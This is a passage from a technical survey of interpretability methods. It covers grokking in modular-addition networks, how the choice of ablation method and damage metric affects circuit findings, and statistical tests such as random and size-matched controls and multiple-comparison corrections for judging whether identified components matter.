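He et al. tracked a two-layer network that adds modulo 23, using measures that don't need a list of key frequencies for the whole network. One, the inverse participation ratio, measures how concentrated each neuron's weights are on a single wave. It divides the sum of the fourth powers of the Fourier coefficients by the square of the sum of their squares, so it is 1 for one wave and 1/n for n equally strong waves.

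They also found that the network memorises first, but they divide the generalisation that follows into two stages. In the first, each neuron's strongest frequency keeps growing while weight decay prunes the others, and test loss drops sharply. In the second, from about step 10,000, weight decay dominates and test accuracy slowly approaches 100%. Their account differs from the 2023 one in two ways. The overall size of the weights was still growing in the first stage, whereas in Nanda and colleagues' network it fell during circuit formation. The memorising network also already contained a distorted Fourier solution, with many frequencies growing at different speeds in each neuron. The two groups trained different networks on different shares of the data, so these differences may come from the networks rather than from how each group interpreted them.

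Swaroop (2026), in *Latent Algorithmic Structure Precedes Grokking*, makes a stronger case for early structure. He trained small networks without attention to add modulo 97 and saved a copy of each when it first reached 99% accuracy on the training pairs, while its accuracy on unseen pairs was still near zero. He then replaced each neuron's weights with ideal waves that matched their strongest frequency and peak positions. The rebuilt networks answered a substantial share of unseen pairs correctly. In networks trained with 30% of the labels corrupted, the finished network got 0.40% of unseen pairs right, and the rebuilt version got 95.8%. Swaroop also applied the procedure to random weights and concluded that it does not create the effect.

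This seems to contradict Nanda and colleagues, who describe the key frequencies as unused during memorisation, but the two methods measure different things. Swaroop's rebuilding gives every neuron a clean wave of standard height, a cleanup the network has not yet done. It shows that the weights contain the right frequencies and positions, while excluded loss shows whether the network's outputs depend on them. Both results could hold in the same network if the structure were present early but its effect on the outputs were outweighed by that of everything else.

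A third measure supports the idea that usable features come before correct outputs. *Flat Loss, Evolving Features* periodically fitted a new output layer to the hidden features of the modulo-31 networks described earlier, using only the training pairs and without installing the layer in the network. The new layer reached 90% accuracy on unseen pairs more than 3,000 updates before the network's own output layer did, and the training loss varied by less than 8% during that period. This test requires no choice of frequencies and uses no test data for fitting, so it avoids both weaknesses of excluded loss, although the networks were trained with an unusual update rule.

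The role of weight decay is less settled than the phases. *Grokking at the Edge of Numerical Stability* (2025) attributes the failure to generalise without regularisation to rounding errors in the softmax function. Its experiments used more precise numbers or a more stable version of softmax, and produced grokking without regularisation in settings where it had been absent. It is unclear whether this explains why Nanda and colleagues' networks needed regularisation, because Nanda's code already computed the loss at higher precision. *The Geometric Inductive Bias of Grokking* found that the effect of weight decay also depends on the architecture. In a network whose internal activations always have length 1, the Fourier structure was strong without weight decay and much weaker with it. Golechha, in *Progress Measures for Grokking on Real-world Tasks*, observed grokking outside the range of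 weight sizes that the usual explanation predicts, and disputes that weight size is its main cause.

None of these measures explains why training finds Fourier waves. *Probability-Signature Dynamics* (2026) calls this the "forward" question and considers it not fully answered. Waves can represent modular addition, but that does not mean gradient-based training must discover them.

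## What should replace a removed part, and how should the damage be measured?

Zero was a neutral replacement for the waves in the logits, but most parts of a network have no such value. A hidden neuron passes a number to the next layer on every input, so a researcher who removes the neuron has to replace that number with another, and the choice can determine whether the neuron looks important.

### The main kinds of ablation

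Let A(x) be a part's output on input x. *Optimal ablation for interpretability* (Li and Janson, 2024) compares several replacements for A(x), including optimal ablation, which it introduces.

| Ablation | Replacement for A(x) | Question it answers |
|---|---|---|
| Zero | 0 | Does the network need this part to output anything at all? |
| Mean | E[A(X)], the average over inputs | Does the network need the output to vary with the input? |
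| Resample | A(x′), for a randomly drawn input x′ | Does it matter whether the output belongs to this input or to another? |
| Counterfactual | A(π(x)), where π(x) is an edited copy of x | Does the network need the detail that the edit changed? |
| Optimal | a*, the least damaging constant | How well could the rest of the network do with no information from this part? |

The constant for optimal ablation is

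a* = the value of a that minimises E[L(M(x; a), M(x))]

where M(x) is the network's normal output, M(x; a) is its output with a in place of A(x), and L measures how far apart the two are.

Suppose a neuron's output always stays between 4.9 and 5.1, with a mean of 5. It carries almost no information about the input, but it still affects the logits. If its weight is 0.4 for the answer 37 and −0.2 for the answer 40, it adds about 2 to the first logit and subtracts about 1 from the second. Zeroing the neuron therefore lowers the logit for 37 by about 3 relative to the logit for 40 on every input, so the network gets the answer wrong wherever 37 was correct and led 40 by less than about 3. Mean ablation instead fixes the output at 5, which changes neither logit by more than 0.04.

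Both results are correct. The network depends on the constant, much as it depends on its other fixed weights, but a claim that the neuron helps to compute a sum is about how its output varies. Zero ablation can't distinguish dependence on the constant from dependence on the variation. This problem arose in one network that researchers examined in 2026, where always-active neurons looked important only under zero ablation.

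Mean ablation has a different weakness. It may set the part to a value that the part never takes. For example, a neuron that outputs 0 on half the inputs and 10 on the other half would be set to 5. Li and Janson show that the mean is the best constant if the rest of the network is linear in the part and error is measured as squared distance. The first condition holds for the hidden neurons of the addition network, since the neuron-logit map only multiplies and adds. It generally fails for a part in an early layer of a deep network.

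Resample ablation replaces a part's value with one the part really takes, but on a different input, so the replacement can mislead the rest of the network. Li and Janson give the example of a classifier that has two possible inputs, each with its own label, and relies on a single part to tell them apart. If the part's information were missing, a sensible classifier would give each label a probability of one half, for a loss of ln 2, or about 0.69. If the part instead carries its value from the other input, the classifier is certain of the wrong label and the loss is infinite.

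Replacing a part's value can harm the network's performance in two ways, called deletion and spoofing. Deletion removes the information the part carried. Spoofing inserts a value that may make the network treat one input as another, or that may conflict with what the other parts carry and so lead to activations that never arose in training. Only the damage from deletion measures how much the network needed the part's information.

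The attention test on the addition network shows how large the second effect can be. With the heads' output set to zero, no information about a or b could reach the equals sign, so the logits were the same for every pair. A network without that information can still achieve a loss of 4.73 by giving every answer equal probability, but Nanda and colleagues measured 24.3. The extra 19.6 came from the network giving some answers much higher probability than others.

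### Choosing the least damaging constant

Optimal ablation tries to minimize spoofing by replacing the part with a*, the constant that does the least damage on average. No formula gives a*, so Li and Janson start from the mean and adjust it by gradient descent. In principle, no other replacement that ignores the input can do less damage. A random replacement does the average damage of the constants it draws from, which can't be lower than the damage from a*.

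Li and Janson compared the methods on indirect object identification (IOI) in GPT-2 small, a 2019 language model with 12 layers of 12 attention heads. In a sentence such as "After Ann and Tom had lunch, Ann gave the bill to", the next word should be "Tom". For counterfactual ablation, they replaced only the names in the sentence with random others. They ablated each of the 144 heads and 12 hidden layers one at a time.

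| Ablation | Average damage | Rank correlation with counterfactual ablation |
|---|---|---|
| Zero | 0.0584 | 0.590 |
| Mean | 0.0405 | 0.825 |
| Resample | 0.0559 | 0.828 |
| Optimal | 0.0035 | 0.907 |

For the median component, optimal ablation did 11.1% as much damage as zero ablation and 33.0% as much as mean ablation. Li and Janson conclude that spoofing accounts for most of the damage the older methods measure. The low damage isn't independent evidence for optimal ablation, because the method chooses replacements that keep damage low. The rank correlation is better evidence if one accepts counterfactual ablation as a standard. Counterfactual ablation is limited, though, because a researcher must design the edit separately for each task and the edited input still contains much information about the original.

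Optimal ablation also becomes riskier as more parts are removed. The constants can't carry information about a particular input, but gradient descent fits them to the task, so they may carry information about the task as a whole. With thousands of constants, some of the measured performance may come from the fitting rather than from the parts that remain.

### Activations the network has never produced

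Grant, Han and colleagues (2025) consider more than ablation in *Addressing divergent representations from causal interventions on neural networks*. They prove that swapping single coordinates between natural activations will eventually produce an unnatural one, for nearly any shape that the natural activations form. On the addition network's circle for one frequency, for example, the number 0 sits at (1, 0), and some other number sits close to (0, 1), a quarter of the way round. Combining the cosine of the first with the sine of the second gives roughly (1, 1). Each coordinate is normal, but the point is about 1.41 times as far from the centre as any number's point.

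Grant and colleagues also examined three common ways of altering activations in trained networks. With all three, the altered activations differed from natural ones by more than natural samples differed from each other. They stress that this doesn't make the methods invalid. A change is harmless to a claim about behaviour if it doesn't affect later layers. It is "pernicious" if it activates a normally inactive pathway, which may then produce the answer the researcher predicted. Unnatural activations can therefore create false support for an account, as well as damage that isn't due to the missing part.

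Rejecting every unfamiliar activation would be too strict. Li and Janson point out that a neuron's value can usually be worked out from the other neurons in its layer, so almost any replacement creates a combination that never occurs naturally. Such a combination is a problem only if the rest of the network processes it incorrectly. *Right Answer, Wrong Mechanism* (2026) provides cases in which the harmful interventions are known, so researchers can score methods for detecting them.

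Another option is to train the network with dropout, which sets random parts to zero during training, so that the network learns to treat zero as missing information. But dropout produces a different network, so it is little help in explaining one that already exists. It also tends to make the network spread each computation over many parts.

### How far the choice changes a result

A circuit is a subset of a network's parts and connections said to carry out one task. To measure its faithfulness, researchers usually ablate everything outside it and record how much of the full network's performance survives. Miller, Chughtai and Saunders (2024), in *Transformer Circuit Faithfulness Metrics are not Robust*, counted six choices in such a test, including the replacement value, whether to ablate whole parts or single connections, and whether to ablate at every word or only at certain positions.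 The seven earlier studies they reviewed all used different combinations.

Miller and colleagues mainly test the GPT-2 circuit for indirect object identification (IOI) that Wang and colleagues proposed in 2023. The score is the percentage of the logit difference (the correct name's logit minus the other name's) that remains after ablation. Wang and colleagues obtained 87%. When Miller and colleagues ablated connections instead of whole parts, the scores rose substantially, in one version to a median well over 100%. Resample ablation gave lower scores than mean ablation, and ablating at every word position also lowered them. Some combinations of these choices produced scores below 0%, meaning the circuit gave the wrong name the higher logit.

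The score also depends on whether averaging comes before or after division. Suppose the full network's logit differences on two sentences are 4 and 0.5, and the circuit's are 3 and 1. Dividing the circuit's average by the network's gives 2/2.25, or 89%. Dividing sentence by sentence gives 75% and 200%, which average 138%. Wang and colleagues divided the averages. Miller and colleagues got much higher scores by averaging the sentence scores instead. Those scores also varied widely, with a few in the tens of thousands of per cent, so the average may be good even if the circuit behaves unlike the network on many sentences.

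The replacement value can even change which circuit is correct. Miller and colleagues studied a tiny transformer whose algorithm was known because its weights came from compiling a program. It outputs the fraction of characters so far that are the letter x. One connection carries only each character's position, which is the same for every input. The connection looks unnecessary under resampling, which preserves this information, but essential under zeroing, which destroys it. Three automated methods for finding circuits had seemed to make mistakes on this network, but all three recovered the circuit perfectly once they used the same kind of ablation that defined the correct circuit.

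Spoofing appears in Miller and colleagues' test of a circuit that recalls which of three sports an athlete plays. Mean-ablating the whole model left its accuracy at about 33%, the same as random guessing. Resample ablation reduced accuracy to 0%, because the replacement always came from an athlete in a different sport. They conclude that the ablation partly defines the task. For IOI, they recommend zero ablation to researchers who want to include the mechanism that makes the model output a name, and mean ablation to those who want only the mechanism that selects the right name.

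Li and Janson found that the choice of replacement also affects how good the hand-built indirect object identification (IOI) circuit looks. Under the older ablation methods, an automated search found smaller circuits with 84% to 85% less loss than the hand-built one. Under optimal ablation, the best circuit of the same size had only 29% less loss.

Results aren't always so sensitive to the choice of replacement. Li and Subramani (2026), in *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?*, removed circuits from five language models on six tasks, using both zero and mean ablation. Across pairs of tasks, the drops in accuracy from the two methods had a correlation of 0.97 for circuits made of heads and hidden layers, and 0.80 or 0.86 for circuits made of neurons, depending on how the circuits were found. *Function Induction and Task Generalization* (2025) studies a language model that has learned from examples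 to add one to every sum. Three kinds of ablation each reduced accuracy on the off-by-one answers to 0% and raised accuracy on ordinary addition to 100%.

These findings don't necessarily conflict with those of Miller and colleagues, because two measurements can be highly correlated even when one is consistently larger. Li and Subramani also removed the circuit itself, whereas the IOI tests replaced everything outside it, which usually introduces far more unfamiliar values at once. *Beyond Transfer Accuracy* (2026) found that zero ablation gave more variable faithfulness scores than mean ablation in tests that kept only selected heads.

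Other recent results fall between these extremes. *Conditional Co-Ablation* (2026) ranked heads by the damage from removing each one, to find backup heads, which compensate when others are removed. On a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect, the ranking scored 0.603 with zero ablation and 0.753 with mean ablation.

Because the score depends on the ablation method, a researcher can also choose the method that makes a circuit look best. *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits* (2025) found it much easier to get good scores by patching in activations from other inputs, but the resulting circuits were unsatisfying, so it used mean ablation. *Causal Localization of Evidence Effects in Transformers* (2026) instead reports the effect of a fixed set of heads under several interventions, so readers can see how much the effect depends on the intervention.

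### Choosing a measure of damage

Researchers also have to decide what to measure after the ablation. Accuracy counts right answers. Log-probability is the logarithm of the probability on the correct answer, so for a one-word answer it is simply minus the loss. The logit difference compares the correct answer with one chosen rival, and the margin compares it with the strongest rival. Kullback–Leibler divergence measures how far the new probabilities Q are from the original ones P, whichever answer is correct:

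D(P, Q) = the sum over answers y of P(y) ln(P(y)/Q(y))

The table applies these measures to an invented network that chooses between 37, 40 and 52, where 37 is correct.

| Effect of the ablation | Logits for 37, 40, 52 | Right answer? | Loss | Logit difference, 37 minus 40 | Margin | Divergence |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 6, 2, 0 | Yes | 0.021 | 4 | 4 | 0 |
| Correct logit falls | 3, 2, 0 | Yes | 0.349 | 1 | 1 | 0.27 |
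| Unexpected rival rises | 6, 2, 7 | No | 1.318 | 4 | −1 | 1.28 |
| Correct logit rises | 9, 2, 0 | Yes | 0.001 | 7 | 7 | 0.04 |

Accuracy misses the first change, and the logit difference misses the second because it doesn't include the new competing answer. For IOI, the logit difference would not show that a model had stopped producing names altogether, as long as the correct name still had a higher logit than the other name.

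In the last row the network improves, so its loss falls, but the divergence rises because the output has changed. Similarly, keeping only the key frequencies of the addition network lowered its loss but slightly changed its output. Li and Janson prefer divergence because, when judged by loss, a circuit can score well by leaving out mechanisms that hurt performance on the task. Loss is a reasonable choice for explaining how the network gets its answers right, and divergence for explaining everything it does.

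Faithfulness scores also need a zero point. *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* (2026) uses

faithfulness = (m(circuit) − m(all ablated)) / (m(full network) − m(all ablated))

where m is the chosen measure. If the logit difference is 4 for the full network, 3 for the circuit and 2 with everything ablated, this gives 50%. The simpler ratio of circuit to network gives 75%, although two thirds of the circuit's score survives without any of its parts.

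Accuracy can also fail to reflect damage when it starts at 0% or 100%. A network that already gets everything wrong can't do worse, and one that gets everything right by a wide margin can lose much of that margin without making an error, as the idealised addition network did when it lost one frequency.

An accuracy of zero doesn't show whether a model has lost a specific skill or stopped producing readable text. In *Thinking Sparks!*, Park, Jeong and Kang (2025) zeroed small groups of heads in two language models trained for mathematical and scientific reasoning. In the smaller model, removing heads associated with reasoning lowered four benchmark scores by 1.5 to 10 points, while removing heads associated with trivia questions lowered all four to 0.00. The zeros probably don't mean that the trivia heads do the reasoning, since the model may have stopped producing readable text. In the larger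 model, removing the trivia heads raised two scores and slightly lowered the other two.

### Removing the wrong thing

Ablation code may also remove something other than the intended part. In *When Do Attention-Head Ablations Support Causal Claims?*, Huang (2026) found such an error in existing code for GPT-2 small and measured its effect.

The 12 heads in a GPT-2 layer each produce a list of numbers. The layer joins the lists end to end and multiplies the result by a weight matrix, the output projection, so each number that leaves the layer can depend on all 12 heads. The faulty code zeroed one twelfth of the numbers after this step. To remove a head, the code has to zero that head's numbers before the projection.

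Suppose a layer has two heads that output 3 and 1, and its projection returns their sum and difference, 4 and 2. Removing the first head would change the layer's output to 1 and −1. Zeroing the first number after the projection instead gives 0 and 2, which removes part of the second head's contribution and leaves part of the first head's.

Huang tested both versions on a copying task. The model saw four common words, then the first three again, and had to supply the fourth. Huang split 200 such examples into a discovery half for choosing heads and a held-out half for testing them. To measure each head's effect, Huang zeroed that head alone and averaged the fall in the log-probability of the correct word. Across the 144 heads, the effects from the faulty and correct versions had a correlation of 0.057, and the two lists of the five most important heads had no head in common.

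The study also included simple addition problems as a control task. GPT-2 small scored 99.5% on copying and 0.0% on addition. Accuracy on addition couldn't fall any further, and accuracy on copying wouldn't change if the model became less confident but still gave the same answer. Log-probability could still show damage on both tasks. Its average was −0.83 for copying, which corresponds to a probability of about 44% on the correct word, and −7.44 for the addition answers.

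Using the correct version, Huang chose the five heads with the largest effects in the discovery half. In the held-out half, removing one of them lowered the log-probability of the correct word by 0.412 on average, which cuts its probability by about a third. The average was 0.029 for random heads and 0.051 for other heads from the same layers. None of 1,000 random sets of five matched the chosen heads, which gives a p-value of 0.001 (the probability of a result at least this large if the chosen heads were no different from random ones). The ranking of all 144 heads was nearly the same in both halves. The heads' importance for copying is therefore unlikely to be an accident of the examples used to choose them.

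It is less clear whether these heads matter specifically for copying. Huang subtracted the damage to addition from the damage to copying and got 0.139, compared with an average of 0.011 for random heads. The p-value was 0.078, above the usual threshold of 0.05. In a larger rerun with 500 examples per task, which Huang had committed to reporting whatever the outcome, the difference shrank to 0.056 and the p-value rose to 0.274.

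The first difference implies that removing one of these heads also lowered the log-probability of the addition answers by about 0.27. Accuracy would not have shown this drop, because the model already got every addition problem wrong. Any fall in copying accuracy would then have looked specific to copying.

In DistilGPT2, a smaller relative with 72 heads, the faulty and correct effects were again almost uncorrelated (0.001) and shared none of their top five heads. The chosen heads did appear specific to copying in this model (difference = 0.492, p = 0.001).

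Huang used only zero ablation and doesn't claim to know what any of these heads compute. Four of the five heads in GPT-2 small are in the first two layers, where their output feeds nearly everything that follows. Some of the measured damage could come from removing a constant output that later layers rely on, as with the neuron that always outputs 5. Mean ablation would help to separate that damage from the damage caused by losing information that varies with the input.

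## Do the identified frequencies matter more than chance would allow?

Huang compared the chosen attention heads with 1,000 random sets of heads. The key frequencies of an addition network need a similar comparison, because some of the 56 frequencies will always be stronger than the rest, even in a table of random numbers.

A null hypothesis is the assumption that the researcher's finding is nothing special. Here it could be that the five identified frequencies matter no more than any other five. The researcher calculates or simulates the results to expect if this is true. The spread of those results is the null distribution, and the p-value is the probability of getting a result at least as extreme as the real one if the null hypothesis is true. Researchers usually call a result significant if p is below 0.05.

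A useful null hypothesis compares the identified frequencies with something else, rather than stating that removing them has no effect. In a dense network, changing any input changes the output at least slightly, so a null hypothesis of no effect is always false and we learn nothing by rejecting it. Burns, Thomason and Tansey (2020) make this point about input features in *Interpreting Black Box Models via Hypothesis Testing*, and it also applies to a network's internal parts.

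### How concentrated would a random embedding be?

If all the weights in the 113 × 128 embedding were independent random numbers, each of the 56 frequencies would hold 1/56 of the energy (the squared norm) on average, so five frequencies chosen in advance would hold 8.9%. Choosing the five strongest after looking at the spectrum would raise their share only to about 10.4%. The increase is small because each frequency's energy is a sum of 256 squared coefficients, a cosine and a sine for each of the 128 dimensions, and random variation mostly averages out over that many terms.

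Choosing a frequency after looking at the weights matters much more when each frequency has fewer coefficients. In the modulo-31 networks of Sager and colleagues, each neuron in the first hidden layer has only four coefficients per frequency, a cosine and a sine for each of the two input numbers. If the weights were random, a frequency named in advance would hold 1/15 (6.7%) of a neuron's energy on average, but the strongest of the 15 frequencies would hold about 17%. In the trained networks, the strongest frequency held 66.7% on average. The fair comparison is with 17%, because the researchers picked the strongest frequency in the trained networks, and a null distribution has to repeat every selection step of the real analysis.

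Besides random weights, a permutation test can also serve as a baseline. It keeps the trained weights but shuffles which row of the embedding belongs to which number. The researcher shuffles the table perhaps 999 times, each time repeating the Fourier transform and taking the five strongest frequencies. If the order of the numbers had nothing to do with the weights, the real table would look like just another shuffle. *ConceptTracer* (2026) tests associations between neurons and concepts by shuffling the concept labels, and notes that this only requires the samples to be exchangeable, whereas conventional tests make stronger assumptions about how the data are distributed.

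The two baselines differ because shuffling an embedding's rows does not change how many directions it occupies. An embedding made of five equally strong circles occupies only ten, so each frequency's energy after shuffling depends on far fewer independent terms, and the five strongest frequencies would hold about 14% of the energy instead of 10.4%.

Trained networks are far above either baseline. *A Systematic Empirical Study of Grokking* (2026) found that the five strongest frequencies held 98.5% of the embedding's energy in a transformer and about 75% in two networks without attention. The transformer's five include frequency 0, which is the average and not a wave, so its figure is not strictly comparable with the others, but the gap between the trained networks and the baselines is still much too large to be due to chance.

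A network can fail this test and still contain the structure. For example, the multiplication networks described earlier would score close to the null distribution unless the researcher first relabelled the numbers by their discrete logarithms.

### Do random sets of frequencies work as well?

A concentrated spectrum doesn't show that the network relies on the frequencies. To test that, a researcher can compare the effect of the chosen set with the effects of random sets of the same size:

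1. Keep only the chosen frequencies, or remove only those, and record the loss or accuracy.
2. Do the same for B random sets of equally many frequencies.
3. Count how many random sets have an effect at least as strong as the chosen set's, and call this number r.
4. Calculate p = (r + 1)/(B + 1).

Adding one to the numerator and denominator counts the chosen set as one of the possible draws. Burns and colleagues use the same formula and note that the correction keeps the p-value valid for a finite number of draws. It also prevents p from being zero. The smallest possible value is 0.05 with 19 draws and 0.001 with 999.

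Of the 3,819,816 ways to choose five frequencies from 56, 38.5% include at least one of the five key frequencies, so random sets drawn from all 56 will sometimes have part of the key set's effect. This makes the test harder to pass but doesn't invalidate it. Drawing only from the other 51 frequencies gives a cleaner contrast, but it tests whether the key frequencies matter more than the rest, not whether the chosen set stands out among all possible sets.

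In Nanda and colleagues' main network, deleting any one of the five key frequencies did harm, and deleting any other single frequency did not. Five frequencies picked at random would have a 1 in 3,819,816 chance of being those five. But Nanda and colleagues had picked the key frequencies for their strength in the neuron-logit map, which produces most of the logits, and they then deleted frequencies from those logits. A frequency that is nearly absent from the map contributes little to the logits, so deleting it was almost bound to be harmless. The match is therefore much weaker evidence than the odds suggest.

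Sager and colleagues avoided some of this circularity by choosing and removing frequencies at the network's input and measuring the effect at its output. They ranked the 15 frequencies using only the first layer's weights and no data. In each network, they kept or removed the top frequencies and compared the result with the average of 20 random draws of frequencies. They tested five random seeds under ordinary training and five under "credit equalization", an altered training rule that gives every first-layer neuron an equally strong learning signal. The table shows average accuracy on unseen pairs, where guessing would score 0.03.

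| Frequencies kept or removed | Ordinary training, top | Ordinary training, random | Equalized training, top | Equalized training, random |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Keep 4 | 0.57 | 0.21 | 0.42 | 0.23 |
| Keep 8 | 0.97 | 0.58 | 0.86 | 0.64 |
| Remove 4 | 0.44 | 0.83 | 0.73 | 0.87 |
| Remove 8 | 0.06 | 0.44 | 0.23 | 0.50 |

With ordinary training, removing four top frequencies does about as much damage as removing eight random ones. The top frequencies also matter under equalized training, but the gap is smaller because the network relies on more frequencies. There are so few frequencies in total that a random set of eight contains 4.3 of the top eight on average, so a good part of the damage in the "random" columns comes from removing top frequencies. The true difference between strong and weak frequencies is probably larger than the table suggests.

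Some networks use every frequency, which leaves no unused ones to serve as a control set. He et al. trained a modulo-23 network in which each of the 512 neurons is tuned to one frequency, and together the neurons cover all 11.

### Matching the controls for size

Sager and colleagues' random sets match the top sets in number but not in strength. The top frequencies are by definition the ones with the largest weights, so removing four of them changes the network more than removing four random ones. Some of the extra damage may come from the size of that change, regardless of what the weights encode. A matched control has to be the same kind of component as the identified part and have the same strength.

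In Nanda and colleagues' main network, frequency 31 would be a natural control for deletions from the embedding, because it is prominent there but the later layers barely use it. If deleting frequency 31 from the embedding did little to hurt performance while deleting frequency 14 hurt it a great deal, the size of the deleted weights could hardly explain the difference.

Fuentes and colleagues measured the distortion at each key frequency, which is how far the computation departs from an ideal multiplication of waves. The cosine and sine of a frequency define two directions in the embedding, which span a plane. For comparison, the researchers built 20 random planes and scaled them to the typical norm of the key planes (norm matching), because distortion can depend on how far the inputs move. The five key planes had distortions between 0.302 and 0.435, and the random planes had a median of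 0.697. But three random planes, at 0.401, 0.430 and 0.431, fell within the key planes' range.

A rank test on these numbers gives p = 0.00045. The test counts the pairs in which a random plane has less distortion than a key plane. There are 4 such pairs out of 100, where chance would give about 50. If all 25 planes were interchangeable, the five key planes would be equally likely to occupy any of 53,130 sets of positions in the ranking. Twelve of those sets give a count of 4 or less. Doubling 12/53,130, to allow for a difference in either direction, gives the p-value.

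The low p-value is consistent with the overlap. The test shows that key planes tend to rank lower than random ones, which can be true even if some random planes rank among them.

Fuentes and colleagues nevertheless treat the p-value as descriptive only. They selected the key planes because earlier work had shown what they do, rather than drawing them at random. All 25 planes also come from one network, so their scores may not be independent. The key and random planes also differ in condition number, which is 1 if a plane's two directions are equally long and perpendicular. It was at most 1.03 for the key planes, but the random planes had a median of 1.34 and a maximum of 2.67. The random planes may show more distortion partly because of their higher condition numbers.

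Other checks had better results. On average, the random planes had 9.5% of their energy in the ten directions of the key frequencies, close to the 10/113, or 8.8%, expected by chance, so they were not accidentally weighted toward or away from those frequencies. When the researchers rescaled the planes to between half and twice the original norm, the random planes' median stayed above the key planes' entire range.

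Researchers can control for the size of the disturbance an ablation causes, as Kousar and Zia (2026) did for image classifiers in *Size-Matched Nulls Reveal What Block Ablation Measures in MambaVision*. Mean ablation replaces a block's output with its mean, which is the same as adding the difference between the mean and the actual output. Their control adds the same numbers in shuffled order, so it disturbs the network at the same place and by the same amount but is unrelated to what the block computed. If the real ablation does more damage than the shuffled one, the excess is evidence that the block's content matters.

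In the smallest MambaVision model, removing a single block lowered accuracy by 0.34 percentage points on average, and the shuffled changes lowered it by almost exactly as much. The same test can detect content when there is some. In some layers of another classifier, DeiT-Small, the real ablation lowered accuracy clearly more than the shuffled changes did, by up to 4.2 points.

A shuffled control can do more damage than the real ablation. In DeiT-Small's first layer, the real ablation caused a 1.4-point drop and the shuffled one a 10.1-point drop, perhaps because shuffling can move large values into places where the network normally has small ones. Kousar and Zia therefore also tried flipping the signs of randomly chosen values, which leaves each value's size in place. In MambaVision, the shuffled and sign-flipped controls gave closely matching results.

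A control needs more than one random draw. For the first block of a third classifier, Swin-T, content appeared to account for 1.65 points of damage based on a single shuffle, but 0.32 points on average over ten shuffles.

### Choosing and testing on the same data

If none of the 56 frequencies matters and their measured effects are pure noise with a standard deviation of 1, the largest effect will still average about 2.3. If the researcher measures that same frequency again on fresh data, its effect will average 0. Selecting a frequency for its high measured effect makes the effect look larger than it is, which Burns and colleagues call the winner's curse.

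One remedy is to choose the frequencies on one part of the data and test them on another, as Huang did. Another is to choose them by a quantity other than the one being tested, as Sager and colleagues did with the first layer's weights. If neither is possible, the null distribution has to include the search, so the researcher compares the best of the 56 real frequencies with the best of 56 in each simulated case, not with a typical simulated frequency.

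Testing many parts separately creates a related problem. If a researcher tests all 56 frequencies at the 0.05 level and none of them matters, an average of 2.8 will still look significant. If the tests are independent, the chance of at least one false alarm is 94%. With 512 neurons, the average is about 26 false alarms. *High-Dimensional Statistics* (2026), a review by statisticians of their field, suggests developing multiple-testing methods for researchers who screen thousands of neurons for circuits.

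The simplest correction is Bonferroni's, which divides the threshold by the number of tests. For 56 frequencies, the threshold becomes 0.05/56, or 0.00089. This keeps the chance of even one false alarm below 5%, but it requires many random draws. With 999 draws, the smallest possible p-value is 0.001, so no frequency could pass, however important it was. Passing requires at least 1,119 draws. The Holm procedure, which Kousar and Zia use, gives the same guarantee but is slightly less strict.

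Researchers who can tolerate a few false alarms may instead control the false discovery rate, the expected share of false alarms among the results they report. The Benjamini–Hochberg procedure sorts the p-values from smallest to largest and compares the one at rank i with 0.05 × i/56. It then accepts the largest p-value that meets its threshold, along with all the smaller ones. If the five key frequencies all had p = 0.001, the fifth would need to be below 0.0045, so 999 draws would be enough for all five to pass. Burns and colleagues note that the guarantee holds for independent tests and for many kinds of positive dependence. Frequencies in one network may depend on each other in other ways, and a stricter version of the procedure covers those cases.

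Fuentes and colleagues tested whether the distortion on a given pair of numbers is related to the network's margin on that pair, separately for each of the five key frequencies. Two of the five correlations, −0.026 and −0.022, fell outside the range that covers 95% of random shuffles. Their p-values are roughly 0.014 and 0.034, by the usual approximation for 8,939 pairs. Neither would pass a Bonferroni correction, which sets the threshold for five tests at 0.01, or a Benjamini–Hochberg correction. Even the stronger correlation accounts for less than 0.1% of the variation in ranks. Fuentes and colleagues had set a correlation threshold of 0.20 in advance and concluded that distortion is not a useful guide to the margin.

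A researcher can avoid the correction for multiple comparisons by testing the chosen frequencies as one set, which is a single test. But trying several set sizes and reporting the best one makes the correction necessary again.

### Networks are the replicates, not number pairs

A p-value also depends on what counts as an independent observation. The addition task supplies thousands of number pairs, and Sager and colleagues held out about 384. If each held-out pair counted as an independent observation, the gap between 0.57 and 0.21 would be about ten standard errors, and the p-value would be below 10⁻²⁰.

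All the pairs pass through the same trained weights, so that number would reflect only how the result would vary with other pairs in the same network. If the researcher has already tested all possible pairs, there are no others. But the claim of interest is usually that networks trained in this way depend on their strongest frequencies, and for that claim each separately trained network is one observation.

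In Sager and colleagues' study, the top frequencies mattered more than random ones did on average in all five seeds, whether they were kept or removed, for every set size from 2 to 14. If top and random frequencies were equally good, each seed would have an even chance of favouring either, and all five would favour the top frequencies with probability 1/2⁵, or 1/32, a one-sided p-value of 0.031. The two-sided p-value is 0.0625, which is not significant at the 0.05 level. The 13 set sizes are not independent observations, because each top set contains all the smaller ones.

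This simple test therefore needs at least five seeds to give a significant result, and with only five, all of them must agree. The sizes of the gaps are more convincing than the p-value. The five seeds share one split of the data into training and held-out pairs, so they show that the result doesn't depend on the starting weights, but not that it holds for other splits.

Hod, Filan and colleagues (2021) used both levels of comparison in *Quantifying Local Specialization in Deep Neural Networks*. They used an algorithm to divide the neurons of image classifiers into groups, then removed each group and compared the damage with the damage from removing each of 19 random groups of the same size in the same layer. They combined the groups' percentiles into one p-value per network and, for each of their smaller designs, combined the p-values of five separately trained networks. They then corrected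 for the number of designs and measures with the Benjamini–Hochberg procedure.

The groups were highly important more often than random groups, but not always more important on average. Both can be true because a percentile shows only how many random groups did less damage, not how much less. The method of combining percentiles also gives extra weight to the most extreme ones, so a network with a few very important groups and many unimportant ones can still get a small p-value. Hod and colleagues therefore report the average effect size alongside the p-value.

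Often only one trained network exists. Kousar and Zia could not measure variation between seeds because MambaVision has only one released set of weights per model size. Using the variation from a different kind of network is risky, and *SFT Leaves a Reproducible Signature in Activation Geometry* (2026) calls this a "borrowed null". For one stage of language-model training, only one public checkpoint and two non-matching comparison runs were available, so the paper reports that stage's result descriptively and leaves it out of its main claim.

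### Running the whole analysis on a network with nothing to find

Each of these comparisons tests one step of an analysis. Researchers can also run the entire analysis on a network known not to contain the proposed mechanism. If the analysis still finds the mechanism there, then finding it in the trained network is little evidence that the trained network contains it.

*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) argues that researchers should do this routinely. The title refers to a 2009 experiment in which neuroscientists put a dead salmon in a brain scanner and showed it photographs of people in social situations. In a standard analysis, activity in parts of the salmon's brain appeared to predict the emotional content of the pictures, because the analysis tested many locations without correcting for their number.

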